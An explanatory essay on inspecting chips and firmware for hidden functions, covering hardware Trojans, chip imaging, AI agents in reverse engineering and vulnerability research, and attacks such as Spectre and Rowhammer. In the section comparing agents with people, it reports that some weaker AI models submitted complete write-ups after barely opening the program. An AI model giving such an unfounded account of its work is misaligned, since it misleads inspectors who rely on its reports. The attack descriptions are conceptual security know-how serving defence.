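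Intel's chips also contain a signal analyser called VISA (Visualization of Internal Signals Architecture), which can show the state of internal wires while the chip runs. Researchers at Positive Technologies reached it through the Management Engine flaw that Intel fixed in 2017, without modifying the motherboard. According to their summary, reproduced on the website Firmware Security, they partly reconstructed the chipset's internal design and found dozens of devices that are invisible to the user but can access certain critical data. They believe Intel uses VISA to check chips during manufacturing. VISA could also let inspectors watch signals that never reach the chip's pins, but Intel shares its documentation only under a confidentiality agreement.

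Attackers have found undocumented hardware functions before inspectors did. In December 2023 the security company Kaspersky published its analysis of the hardware flaw used in Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign against iPhones. The attackers had bypassed a hardware memory protection by writing to registers that Apple had not documented. Each write had to include a hash, a short value calculated from the data, so trying random values would probably have had no effect. Kaspersky guessed that the registers were for debugging or testing, or were there by mistake, and could not explain how the attackers knew about them. Apple's firmware did not use the registers, so reading all of it would not have shown an inspector what the registers did.

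### Triggers too rare to test

A function that is switched on can also stay hidden if it responds only to a rare input. Adding two 64-bit numbers has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible inputs. Suppose a processor adds every pair correctly except one, which turns off its memory protection. A billion processors, each trying a billion pairs a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, so a year of testing would almost certainly miss the faulty pair.

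A tester could find shorter triggers by trying every possible value. At a billion tries a second, one processor would get through every 32-bit value in about four seconds. Every 64-bit value would take 585 years, or seven months if a thousand processors shared the work. These times assume that the tester knows where to enter the value and would notice the effect. A function triggered by a particular sequence of ordinary instructions would be harder to find, because the number of possible sequences grows with their length.

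In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) recommend routine functional and electrical tests, including measurements of power use, because they are cheap and leave the chip intact. But they warn that these tests give only limited assurance against a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to a circuit) whose trigger is rare enough.

Making a digital trigger rarer makes it harder to find by testing, but usually adds circuitry that an inspector could find with a microscope. To recognise a particular 128-bit value all at once, a chip has to combine 128 signals, which takes 127 two-input gates in a straightforward design. A 32-bit trigger needs only 31.

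### Comparing a chip with its design file

Designers build most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as inverters. A library of these cells typically has hundreds of types, and the design file sent to the factory records the type and position of every cell on the chip. To compare a chip with this file, inspectors expose and photograph the layer they want, much as the Bochum researchers did to read AMD's microcode ROM. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering, explains that the microscope takes overlapping pictures, which software joins before identifying the structures in them.

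In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues published a large test of this method. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, team member Thorben Moos had designed four chips for his doctorate, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files. His colleagues then searched for differences without knowing what he had changed or where.

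The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells, out of more than 1.5 million. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

Dorschel and colleagues could reanalyse the same chips because the 2023 team had published its images and design data. This is unusual, as Karadağ's team evaluated all 30 sets of published tools or data in its survey and could reproduce the key results for only seven. Dorschel's team developed a method that compares the positions of vias, the small metal connections between layers, and averages 50 copies of each type of cell to remove noise from the images. The table covers the 24 changes in which one cell replaced another.

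| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method found all of these changes on the three older chips and half of them on the newest. Six changes per chip are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the overall figure of 37 out of 40 is a poor guide to how well the method works on smaller features. The new method found every change, but bright spots in the 65-nanometre images caused thousands of false alarms.

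Computing time and false alarms would not prevent a larger inspection. The new analysis of the 28-nanometre chip took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of manual review. At the 2023 rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a design with 100 million cells would produce about 33,000 false alarms. Checking each one for a minute would take a person about 14 weeks of full-time work. But a person cannot resolve an alarm if the two types of cell look the same.

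### Cells that look alike

Some changes would be harder to find than the 2023 ones. A saboteur who knows the inspection method would choose a replacement cell that resembles the original, so Dorschel and colleagues searched the four cell libraries for pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. In most of these pairs, one cell's output is the opposite of the other's.

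To test whether such pairs matter, the team designed a hardware Trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Three replacements in a 65-nanometre version, or two in a 28-nanometre version, would make the processor run every program with the highest privileges. The team made these changes only in design files and did not manufacture the altered processor.

A simple functional test would expose this Trojan, since any program that attempted a forbidden operation would succeed. Dorschel and colleagues say that a version with a trigger would need significantly more replacements. There would then be more changes to see under a microscope, unless the saboteur could make all of them by swapping cells that look alike. Testing and imaging therefore complement each other, but even together they aren't guaranteed to catch every change.

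Dorschel and colleagues expect better microscopes to help only partly, because cells with identical via patterns would still look alike in this kind of image. Designers can solve the problem more easily by not using those cells. Excluding the nine types in the five 28-nanometre pairs increased the processor's area by 0.013% and changed its timing by 0.047%. A saboteur could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. Designers have to exclude the cells before manufacturing, so this does not help someone inspecting a chip already on sale.

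### Features smaller than 28 nanometres

New server processors have much smaller features than the chips in these experiments. Published comparisons of chips below 28 nanometres with their design files are hard to find, and Karadağ and colleagues describe a widening gap between academic research and modern manufacturing. They also say that the equipment costs millions of dollars, so it is used mainly in national security and supply-chain work. Some governments may therefore be able to inspect smaller features than the published research suggests.

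Other studies have taken parts of this work further. Kollenda read out the microcode ROM in a 14-nanometre Zen 1 processor, which shows that outsiders can image at least one regular structure at that size. In *SAMSEM* (2026), Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues trained an AI model to trace the metal wiring in images of 14 chips, with features as small as 20 nanometres. The Bochum comparison examined only the lowest layers, so it did not cover most of this wiring. At still smaller sizes, *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors* (2025) applies electron imaging to the type of transistor used in the newest processors.

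An inspector has to cover the entire chip as well as resolve its smallest features. Imaging one square centimetre with pixels 5 nanometres wide takes 4 trillion pixels per layer. A microscope that recorded a million pixels a second would need 46 days for each layer and nearly two years for 15 layers. Ten microscopes, each imaging some of the layers of its own copy of the chip, could finish in about ten weeks. Halving the pixel width would quadruple these times. A government could inspect one important chip this way, but not every chip in a data centre.

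### Sparing the chip

Inspectors destroy the chip they image, so they have to assume that the chips still in use match it. X-rays could in principle image a chip without destroying it. *BeST* (2026) reports a three-dimensional image of part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, made up of cubes 8.8 nanometres wide, but the researchers first had to thin the chip from the back. Dorschel and colleagues note that high-resolution X-ray methods have so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays.

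Laboratory imaging is getting faster but is still slow. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, compared with 240 hours with an older detector. At that rate, imaging all the circuits on a one-square-centimetre chip would take about 950 years if they were 10 micrometres thick. The researchers think they could have achieved similar quality in under two hours, which would reduce the time for the whole chip to about 190 years. Checking a chip with infrared light is much faster, but this works mainly for chips designed for it.

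### Without a design file, or with a dishonest one

Most buyers have no design file. They can compare several copies of a chip, which may reveal a change in one but not a change the maker or factory made in all of them. Otherwise they have to image every layer, recover the netlist and work out what the circuit does. Gehrmann and colleagues' best model had an error rate of 0.62% on chips like those in its training data. A version trained on half of the chips had an error rate of 5.53% on unfamiliar ones. If these rates apply per wire, there would be between 6,200 and 55,300 mistakes in a million wires, and each could make the recovered circuit behave differently from the real one.

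A manufacturer could give selected inspectors the design file, as it could with microcode. This would reveal its most valuable trade secrets to them, though they could work on its premises. Comparing a chip with the file would show them whether the factory had followed the design, but not whether the design itself was safe. Dorschel and colleagues assume the design is safe, since their method looks for changes made after it was finished. VIA's second core and Apple's registers were presumably in their makers' own design files, so a chip containing either would have matched its file. To find functions like these, an inspector has to understand the design as well as compare the chip with it.

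### Changes that ordinary images miss

Even if an image of a chip matches the design file perfectly, the chip may differ from the design in ways the image does not show. Manufacturers dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. A change in doping can alter how a circuit behaves without moving its wires, vias or cells. Dorschel and colleagues cite earlier work that made differences in doping visible with an electron microscope, but they expect uniformly good images of this kind across a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain. An inspector could reduce the cost by imaging only the most sensitive circuits this way, such as those that generate random numbers or enforce memory protection, but would leave the doping in the rest of the chip unchecked.

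An analogue trigger can be rarely activated without adding much visible circuitry. A2, a hardware Trojan that Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues presented in 2016, stores a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. Frequent switching builds up enough charge to activate the Trojan, but in normal use the charge leaks away. The trigger takes up about as much space as a single cell, while a long digital trigger needs a hundred or more gates. It still adds components and connections, so a comparison that covered every cell and wire could find it. *T-TER* (2019) proposes arranging the wiring around important signals so that tampering there leaves evidence. Only the chip's designer can do this, as with the ban on cells that look alike.

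## How much of this work can AI do now?

AI models can already read small compiled programs about as well as skilled people, and much faster. They also find serious faults in code that experts have studied for years. But they miss many others, and many of their initial findings are wrong.

The academic tests described here used models older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Anthropic has also published results from unreleased models. In October, its *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described critical flaws that one such model had found in widely used browsers and operating systems. A month later, its *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reported that an internal model had helped find a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind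 most server firmware. Many people had worked on that code over 18 years without reporting the flaw. These accounts show what a model can find, but measuring how much it misses requires a test with known answers.

### Agents and people on the same programs

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One program used a custom network protocol and the other managed encrypted files. The models worked as agents, choosing their own next steps and operating the disassembler IDA themselves. Like the people, they could read the code but not run it. Each write-up could earn seven points, one for each fact the analyst had to work out about the program. Every model tried each program five times, and the table gives average scores.

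| | Protocol program | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three best models scored within a point of the top ten people. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while those people averaged 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second. The source code of both programs was online before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it.

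People and models covered about the same share of each program but worked differently. On the protocol program, people mostly followed the calls from one function to the next, and 86% of their views were of functions they had already seen. The best models jumped between unconnected functions, and only 8% of their views were repeats. People also renamed functions as they came to understand them. The strongest agents never did, probably because they could keep everything they had read in their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

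That approach works only for programs that fit in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications were too large for a window of a million tokens. On the assumptions used earlier for reading costs, all of Goldmont's microcode would fit in one such window, the code of Management Engine version 11 would need ten, and a full 64-megabyte flash chip would need 160. To read either of the last two, an agent would have to decide what to keep in its window and what to reread, which the agents in this test seldom had to do.

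Some of the weaker models submitted a full write-up after barely opening the program. This happened in 12 of the 17 runs that scored no points. An inspector who received only the write-up might believe that the model had examined the program, so she also needs the log of what it opened.

### Where agents get stuck

The results are less impressive on a wider range of programs. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle is a program with a hidden piece of text that the analyst has to recover. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most, at 62%, and a version of GPT-5.3 for programming solved the fewest, at 45%.

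The researchers also recorded how far each attempt got. On the 61 harder puzzles, the agent worked out the program's branching logic in 54% of both successful and failed attempts, but it understood the program less often in the failed ones. It recognised the central algorithm in 76% of successful attempts and only 46% of failed ones, and worked out what a valid input had to look like in 49% and 19% respectively.

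Raising the budget from $3 to $5 a puzzle let Opus 4.7 solve only 14% of the puzzles it had failed, and no other change to budget or persistence fixed more than 15% of failures. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by competence rather than resources. If they are right, an inspector cannot make up for a weak model by running it longer. A better model may still help, since Opus 4.7 solved about ten percentage points more puzzles than Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, and with one attempt per puzzle, small differences could be due to chance.

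A solved puzzle is also weak evidence that the agent understood the program. On the 27 easier puzzles, agents often found the text without analysing much of the program. Opus 4.7 could give the exact answer to two of them from the description alone, presumably because the solutions were in its training data.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Doria and colleagues, who tested newer models on only two programs. Neither test is much like inspecting firmware, which is larger than the programs tested and has no hidden text that an analyst can find to confirm she has finished.

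### Ten networking stacks

In November 2026 the security company Forescout published a test on ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over networks. Manufacturers build these stacks into industrial controllers, medical equipment and routers.

Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes the method. Code scanners first flagged suspicious patterns, using 32 rules based on Forescout's earlier investigations. Agents built on Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the fault, with researchers intervening where necessary. The process produced 312 distinct suspected faults. Forescout confirmed 99, of which 66 were new.

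The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. Forescout compares this with an earlier investigation that involved roughly nine months of manual code analysis. Forescout's *Project Memoria* reports that the earlier investigation found 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks. If those nine months were one person's full-time work, they came to about 1,500 hours, and the new method was about 17 times faster. This somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the 90 hours exclude the time needed to build the system and write its rules, and the earlier project covered more stacks.

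Infosecurity Magazine puts the cost of the automated code analysis at $935, or $2.58 for each initial finding, including duplicates and false alarms. The cost per confirmed fault was about $9, or between $12 and $23 including the models' part in running the tests. Human labor probably cost more. At $100 an hour, 80 hours of validation would cost $8,000, several times as much as the models.

Inspectors get most firmware without its source code, and inspecting compiled software cost about six times as much as inspecting source code and took twice as long. The tools first had to reconstruct a readable version of the program, which introduced errors and false alarms. At six times $935, an inspection would still cost less than $6,000, so the extra cost would rarely stop anyone.

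Missed faults are a bigger problem. The system rediscovered 33 of the 82 known faults on Forescout's list, or 40%. It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic and had more trouble with mistakes in logic or design, such as "random" values that an attacker can predict.

Human analysts also miss faults. During an earlier test of AI models, Forescout found four new flaws in OpenNDS, a widely deployed networking program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, one was in code that Forescout's analysts had already examined by hand.

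### Estimating what both searches missed

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many faults remain in Forescout's ten stacks. Biologists mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, the 82 known faults are the first catch, the 99 confirmed by the new system are the second, and 33 faults are in both.

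If the system finds the same share of all faults as it found of the known ones, the 99 are about 40% of the total:

82 × 99 / 33 = 246

The two searches together found 82 + 99 − 33 = 148 different faults. About 98 more would remain that neither search found. Because these counts are small, chance alone could move the estimated total by about 50 in either direction.

The method assumes that both searches covered the same code. But Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that only seven of the ten stacks came from Forescout's earlier work, and the published accounts do not show how many of the 66 new faults are in the other three. If 20 of the new faults are in those three, and all 82 known faults are in the first seven, the estimate for the seven would be 82 × 79 / 33, or about 196 faults, with 68 found by neither search.

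The three other stacks have no known faults to rediscover, so a separate estimate for them isn't possible. If the system found 40% of the faults there too, its 20 finds would imply about 30 more unseen, which brings the total back to 98. It may well have found a smaller share, because its scanning rules came from work on other stacks, and then more than 98 would remain.

The estimate also assumes that the two searches were independent, and they were not. Rules based on old faults direct a new search towards similar ones. The models may also have read published descriptions of the old faults during training. Both would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. If an independent search had rediscovered only 25 of the old faults and still found 66 new ones, the same calculation would give 298 faults in total, 150 of them still unseen.

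Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. Suppose the stacks contain another 100 design faults that neither people nor models can recognise. Neither search would find them, so the estimate would still be 246 when the true number was 346. The estimate would be too high if the searches had concentrated on different parts of the code, because they would have been less likely to find the same faults. But what Forescout has disclosed about its method suggests the opposite, so 98 is more likely too low than too high.

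### Eight models on one module

Using several models can reduce blind spots. HD Moore, whose study of server-management firmware relied on AI for much of the reading, gave the same module to eight models. Their combined list had twelve entries. All eight models reported the same six, and two entries came from only one model each. Between two and seven models must have reported each of the remaining four, so the average model reported between 60% and 81% of the list.

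If all twelve entries are real faults, an inspector who used one model would probably miss several of them. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the same pattern at a larger scale, with different models finding different shares of the faults in the same code. The company recommends using one model to find faults and another to check them. It also found that a single agent fills its context window after reading a small part of a large code base, then loses information as it summarises. Cloudflare therefore divides the work into hundreds of separate investigations and stores the results outside the model.

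The six entries that all eight models reported are harder to interpret. They may be obvious, or the models may have learned from similar material to look for the same things, in which case a ninth model would add little. Moore's comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because a fault that all eight missed would not be on the list. Tools of another kind are a better test, and in his main study their results suggested that there were faults the models had all missed.

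### Rebuilt programs and hidden functions

An analyst who can rebuild a program from its machine code presumably understands much of it. In November 2026 the security company Intezer reported that AI agents had reconstructed source code for Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and the malware TinyTurla-NG. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.6 Sol directed the malware reconstruction, with Kimi K3 in three supporting roles. The result was about 3,100 lines of source code.

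Intezer compiled this code and compared it with the original using BinDiff, which matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions by their structure and gave an overall similarity of 92.8%. The researchers call this "a statement about shape". It doesn't measure how often the copy behaves correctly or how much of the program the agents understood. Changing one number in a password check could let anyone in and hardly affect the score. A compiler can also lower the score by arranging the same behaviour differently.

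Intezer checked behaviour separately by comparing each rebuilt function with the original in a more readable form of the machine code. That is better evidence, and it suggests that an inspector could test an AI's account of a firmware module by having the AI rebuild the module and then looking for differences. However, the malware file is only about 290 kilobytes, and the larger rebuilds were less complete. The rebuilt Finder still has gaps in features that depend on other parts of macOS. For Slack, the agents had to build a replacement server from the company's documentation and the traffic they observed. A server built this way would lack any function that the real one did not use while they were watching.

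An inspector looking for a deliberate backdoor needs to find unused functions like these. In a 2026 benchmark that hid backdoors in compiled programs, Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of them without source code. That is impressive, but a saboteur would still have had about an even chance of escaping one search.

There were also false alarms, which matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 programs, one of which has a backdoor, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. She would receive about 50 false alarms, with a 49% chance that the model also flagged the program with the backdoor. She would have to investigate every alarm, and even if she made no mistakes and found nothing, she could not conclude that the programs were clean.

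### Confirming what an agent suspects

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 on real systems, including Windows drivers, the Linux kernel and device firmware. In the kernel, AI-assisted methods produced about 200 distinct crashes. More than 20 of the underlying faults already have public vulnerability numbers.

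One of these faults had been in the kernel for over four years, although Google tests the kernel continuously with random inputs. The fault appeared only when two distant functions ran at almost the same moment. The agent identified the functions as related and directed the random testing towards them. If a model can pick out the pairs of distant pieces of code that are likely to interact, an inspector may not need to read together every pair counted in the earlier cost estimate. The saving depends on how accurately the model picks those pairs, because it won't examine the rest.

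Most Windows drivers come without source code, and most of the faults suspected in them were false alarms. The team first had to improve the decompiled code, for example by recovering the driver's data types and giving functions meaningful names. It then used symbolic execution, which works out mathematically whether any input could lead a program to a given point. This eliminated many of the false alarms, but people still had to sort through the rest.

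Firmware was harder to check because checking it often requires the physical device. In one case, an agent reported that a device used blank keys, which were present in its code, for Bluetooth encryption. When the researchers captured the device's radio traffic, the agent saw that the device did not encrypt the traffic at all and that its settings never activated the code with the blank keys. The agent then withdrew its finding. It had asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer for this kind of check and had suggested models.

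The agents could plan a test and interpret the result, but a person had to obtain and operate the equipment. This and Forescout's 80 hours of validation suggest that confirming faults now takes more human time than finding possible ones.

### Analysis and access

Some of the obstacles described in earlier sections shrink as analysts, human or machine, improve, but others remain because the analysts lack something other than skill.

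| Obstacle | Example | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A full 64-megabyte flash chip | Analysis |
| No source code | Most Management Engine modules | Analysis, at a higher cost |
| Undocumented instructions | AMD's micro-operations | Analysis and a chip that will run test code |
| Encryption, with the keys in the firmware | Supermicro's X10 configuration files | Analysis |
| Encryption, with the key in hardware | Current microcode patches; Huawei's older BMC firmware | The key |
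| A ROM that cannot be read from outside | The boot ROM in newer Management Engines | A flaw, a microscope or the maker's help |
| Code that will not run in an emulator | HPE's BMC operating system | The device |

AI has made the most progress on the volume of material to inspect, where the remaining difficulty is understanding how distant parts interact. The lack of source code also matters less than it did. Doria and colleagues found that the three best models understood two programs about as well from decompiled code as from the original source code. With the source code, the models opened 65% of the functions in one program instead of 89%, and 33% in the other instead of 73%.

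Missing documentation need not stop an analyst. Researchers at the security company Faraday have recovered an undocumented instruction set. A long program contains many clues to what its instructions mean, and an analyst can check a guess against thousands of examples. But the Bochum researchers who decoded AMD's microcode needed a real chip for their tests, and they could not observe the effects of many micro-operations. A better analyst could have designed better experiments, but would still have needed some way to see the results.

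Encryption with a sound key leaves almost nothing to analyse. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so nobody could try them all, and a more intelligent analyst could not shorten the search unless the cipher or the way it was used had a weakness.

In practice, there is often a weakness somewhere, and flaws have already given outsiders access to Goldmont and AMD's Zen processors. An AI that finds more flaws will probably find more ways in, but an inspector cannot count on this, because the maker may not have made the necessary mistake. AI can also speed up physical readout by turning microscope images into circuits or bits, once somebody has prepared the chip and taken the pictures.

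Makers can use the same models with far better inputs. Intel's staff can give a model the source code, the boot ROM and measurements from unlocked chips, while an outsider would have only the firmware files and encrypted patches. Anthropic has kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gives selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing. Intel has used it on its own firmware, though it does not seem to have published detailed results.

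Newer machines could become harder for outsiders to inspect even as AI improves. If Intel's AI models find flaws before outsiders do, the company will fix them, including those that would have let independent researchers copy a ROM or switch on a debugger. Its customers would have safer computers but fewer ways to check them without Intel's help.

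## Would a full account of every part explain the whole machine?

Suppose an inspector has the netlist of every chip, all the microcode and firmware, and the source code of the operating system, and can explain each circuit and routine. She may still be unable to say whether the machine will ever do a particular thing, such as send a password over the network. The machine can be in far more situations than she could examine one by one, and some of its behaviour comes from several parts acting together.

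### More states than anyone can visit

Each bit of memory is either 0 or 1, so a memory of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible states. One kilobyte has 8,192 bits and therefore about 10^2466 states. A billion computers, each checking a billion states a second, would check about 3 × 10^34 of them in a billion years.

Proofs avoid this problem by dealing with whole sets of states. Suppose a program keeps a counter in that kilobyte. The counter starts at zero, and the only instruction that changes it adds two. To prove that the counter is never odd, the inspector considers the set of all states in which the counter's last bit is 0. This set contains half of all the states, or 2^8191. She shows that the starting state is in the set and that no instruction leads out of it, so the counter stays even however long the program runs.

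Most properties take more work, because some states may satisfy the property but lead to a violation at the next step, even though the machine never reaches those states. The inspector then needs an invariant, a more restrictive statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Model checkers are programs that search for a proof or a counterexample automatically. Some group similar states together, check this simplified system, and restore detail where the simplification caused a false alarm. People still do much of the work. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified a small Microsoft processor and found almost all the invariants by hand, by studying failed proof attempts.

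A proof also needs a precisely stated property and a model of the layer below. The argument about the counter assumes that the processor adds correctly and that nothing else writes to the program's memory. If a network card can write there by direct memory access, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the machine. Proofs about larger programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4, depend on similar assumptions about the hardware.

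### Rice's theorem on a finite machine

People sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 to argue that mathematics rules out complete inspection. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to an AI as much as to any other program.

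No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a certain file. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If somebody had a perfect checker for sending the file, they could take any program *P* and write a new program that runs *P* in isolation and then sends the file. The new program would send the file if and only if *P* stops, so the checker would also determine whether *P* stops, which Turing proved impossible.

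Rice's theorem rules out a general method, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as with the counter. A checker can return "unknown" for some programs without contradicting the theorem. An inspector who rejects every program she cannot prove safe will reject some safe ones, but she won't accept an unsafe one if her proofs and assumptions are sound.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of storage and no outside input must return to an earlier state within 2^*n* steps, and from then on it repeats itself. Anyone who watched it for that long would see everything it could ever do. Outside input adds possibilities, but the number of states is still finite. An algorithm could therefore always answer the inspector's question in principle, though it might need longer than the age of the universe.

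Researchers have looked for finite counterparts to Rice's theorem. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* credits Borchert and Stephan with starting this search for Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logic gates. Later work studies automata networks, which are finite systems of interacting elements whose rules are written as circuits. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) describes a broad class of questions about these networks' behaviour that are NP-hard or coNP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Foundations of block-parallel automata networks* (2025) shows that, for one type of network, deciding whether one state can lead to another is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

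These results describe the worst cases. Engineers usually write firmware so that their colleagues can maintain it, which tends to make it easier to analyse than the worst case, but a saboteur could write code to resist analysis. An inspector who is free to reject parts can reject any code for which she fails to find a proof. A buyer who must accept the machine as sold doesn't have this option.

### Spectre and Meltdown

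A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. If the next step depends on that value, the processor predicts which way the program will go and continues on that path, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, so the program computes the same result as it would have without the prediction.

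In 2018, *Spectre Attacks*, by Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, showed that work a processor discards can still reveal secrets. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading the data there. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it may briefly read a secret stored outside the list and use that secret to choose what to load next. The processor discards the result, but the loaded data stays in the cache, its fast internal memory. Cached data is faster to read, so another program may be able to infer the secret by timing its own reads. The team demonstrated Spectre on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based ones from Samsung and Qualcomm.

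Meltdown, published at the same time, defeats the barrier between applications and the operating system. The operating system marks its own memory as forbidden to applications, but according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), vulnerable processors do not enforce this mark during work that they will later discard. An application that reads forbidden memory gets an error, but by then the processor may have used the value in further steps that left a trace in the cache. In *Meltdown* (2018), Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues read up to 503 kilobytes a second this way. They point out that "no security problem arises" in the abstract definition of how the processor computes.

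Intel had the complete designs of the processors affected by Meltdown, which dated back to at least 2010, but two outside groups independently discovered the flaw. The designs included the cache and the circuits that check permissions, so a full account of the parts would have contained the relevant facts. Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed a processor's wrong predictions had no security implications, because the processor undoes their results. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) classifies these leaks as fundamental design flaws, not processor bugs, and notes that leading experts overlooked them for decades.

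Other forms of prediction can leak information too. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) cites SLAP, a 2025 attack on Apple's processors that exploits predictions about which memory address a program will read.

### Rowhammer

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells are in rows, and the memory has to refresh their charge, typically every 64 milliseconds. The memory controller has to open a row before reading it. In *RowHammer*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) summarise their 2014 discovery that opening a row many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits there. A program that only reads memory it is allowed to use could therefore change another program's data.

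The team tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and found the problem in 110, including all those made in 2012 and 2013. As few as 139,000 openings could flip a bit. At the fastest rate they tested, one every 55 nanoseconds, that many take 7.6 milliseconds, well within the refresh interval.

The memory chips arguably failed to meet their specification, since memory should keep its contents until something overwrites them. Kim and colleagues call the effect a breach of memory protection. But the processor and memory controller worked as documented, and the chips showed little sign of a fault in ordinary use. A test thorough enough to reveal all such errors could take days or weeks.

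Even a complete netlist would not have shown the problem, because it records connections but not how much charge one row of memory cells drains from another. An inspector would have needed a physical model of the cells as well as the logical design.

The industry responded by changing memory controllers, chips and standards, according to *Retrospective* (2023). In 2025 *GPUHammer* demonstrated the effect in the memory of graphics processors, where nobody had studied it before. It caused about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. In 2026 *GPUThor*, by Lin, Qu and colleagues, reported about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same model. The cards may have differed in quality, but Lin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *GPUHammer*, attribute most of the increase to their new method. An inspector who relied on the 2025 test would have greatly underestimated how many bits could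 be flipped.

NVIDIA had recommended error correction as a defence. It repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two. With it switched on, Lin's team still caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each one made the card unusable until somebody reset it. They also gained privileges that the program should not have had. Their tests covered four workstation models with one type of memory, so the results may not apply to other accelerators.

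### A simpler case: the BMC and main memory

Interactions between components are sometimes much easier to find. Suppose an inspector has proved that a server's operating system never lets one application read another's memory. The server also has a BMC that can read and write part of main memory, as HPE's iLO 4 can. The operating system and the BMC may both work as intended, but someone who controls the BMC could read an application's data without going through the operating system.

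The inspector can find this problem by listing which components can reach which memory. The example server had at least 15 components that run their own software, which makes at least 105 pairs, so she could check every pair. Spectre would not appear on the list, because the prediction circuits and the cache are both inside the processor. To find it, she would have to consider everything that one program's activity can change and another program can measure, including time.

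### Faults without a specification

An inspector can identify a fault only by comparing what a layer does with what it is supposed to do. A processor can leak secrets and still match its manual if the manual doesn't state what information the processor may reveal. Kocher and colleagues argue that instruction sets need to state this so that hardware and software developers have the same expectations.

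The team tested an existing Intel instruction, `lfence`, as a defence against Spectre. It seemed to stop speculative execution, but the manual did not guarantee this. After reading a draft of the paper, Intel's engineers said they would revise the definition to include the guarantee. Only after that revision could an inspector cite the manual to call a processor faulty if `lfence` failed to stop speculation.

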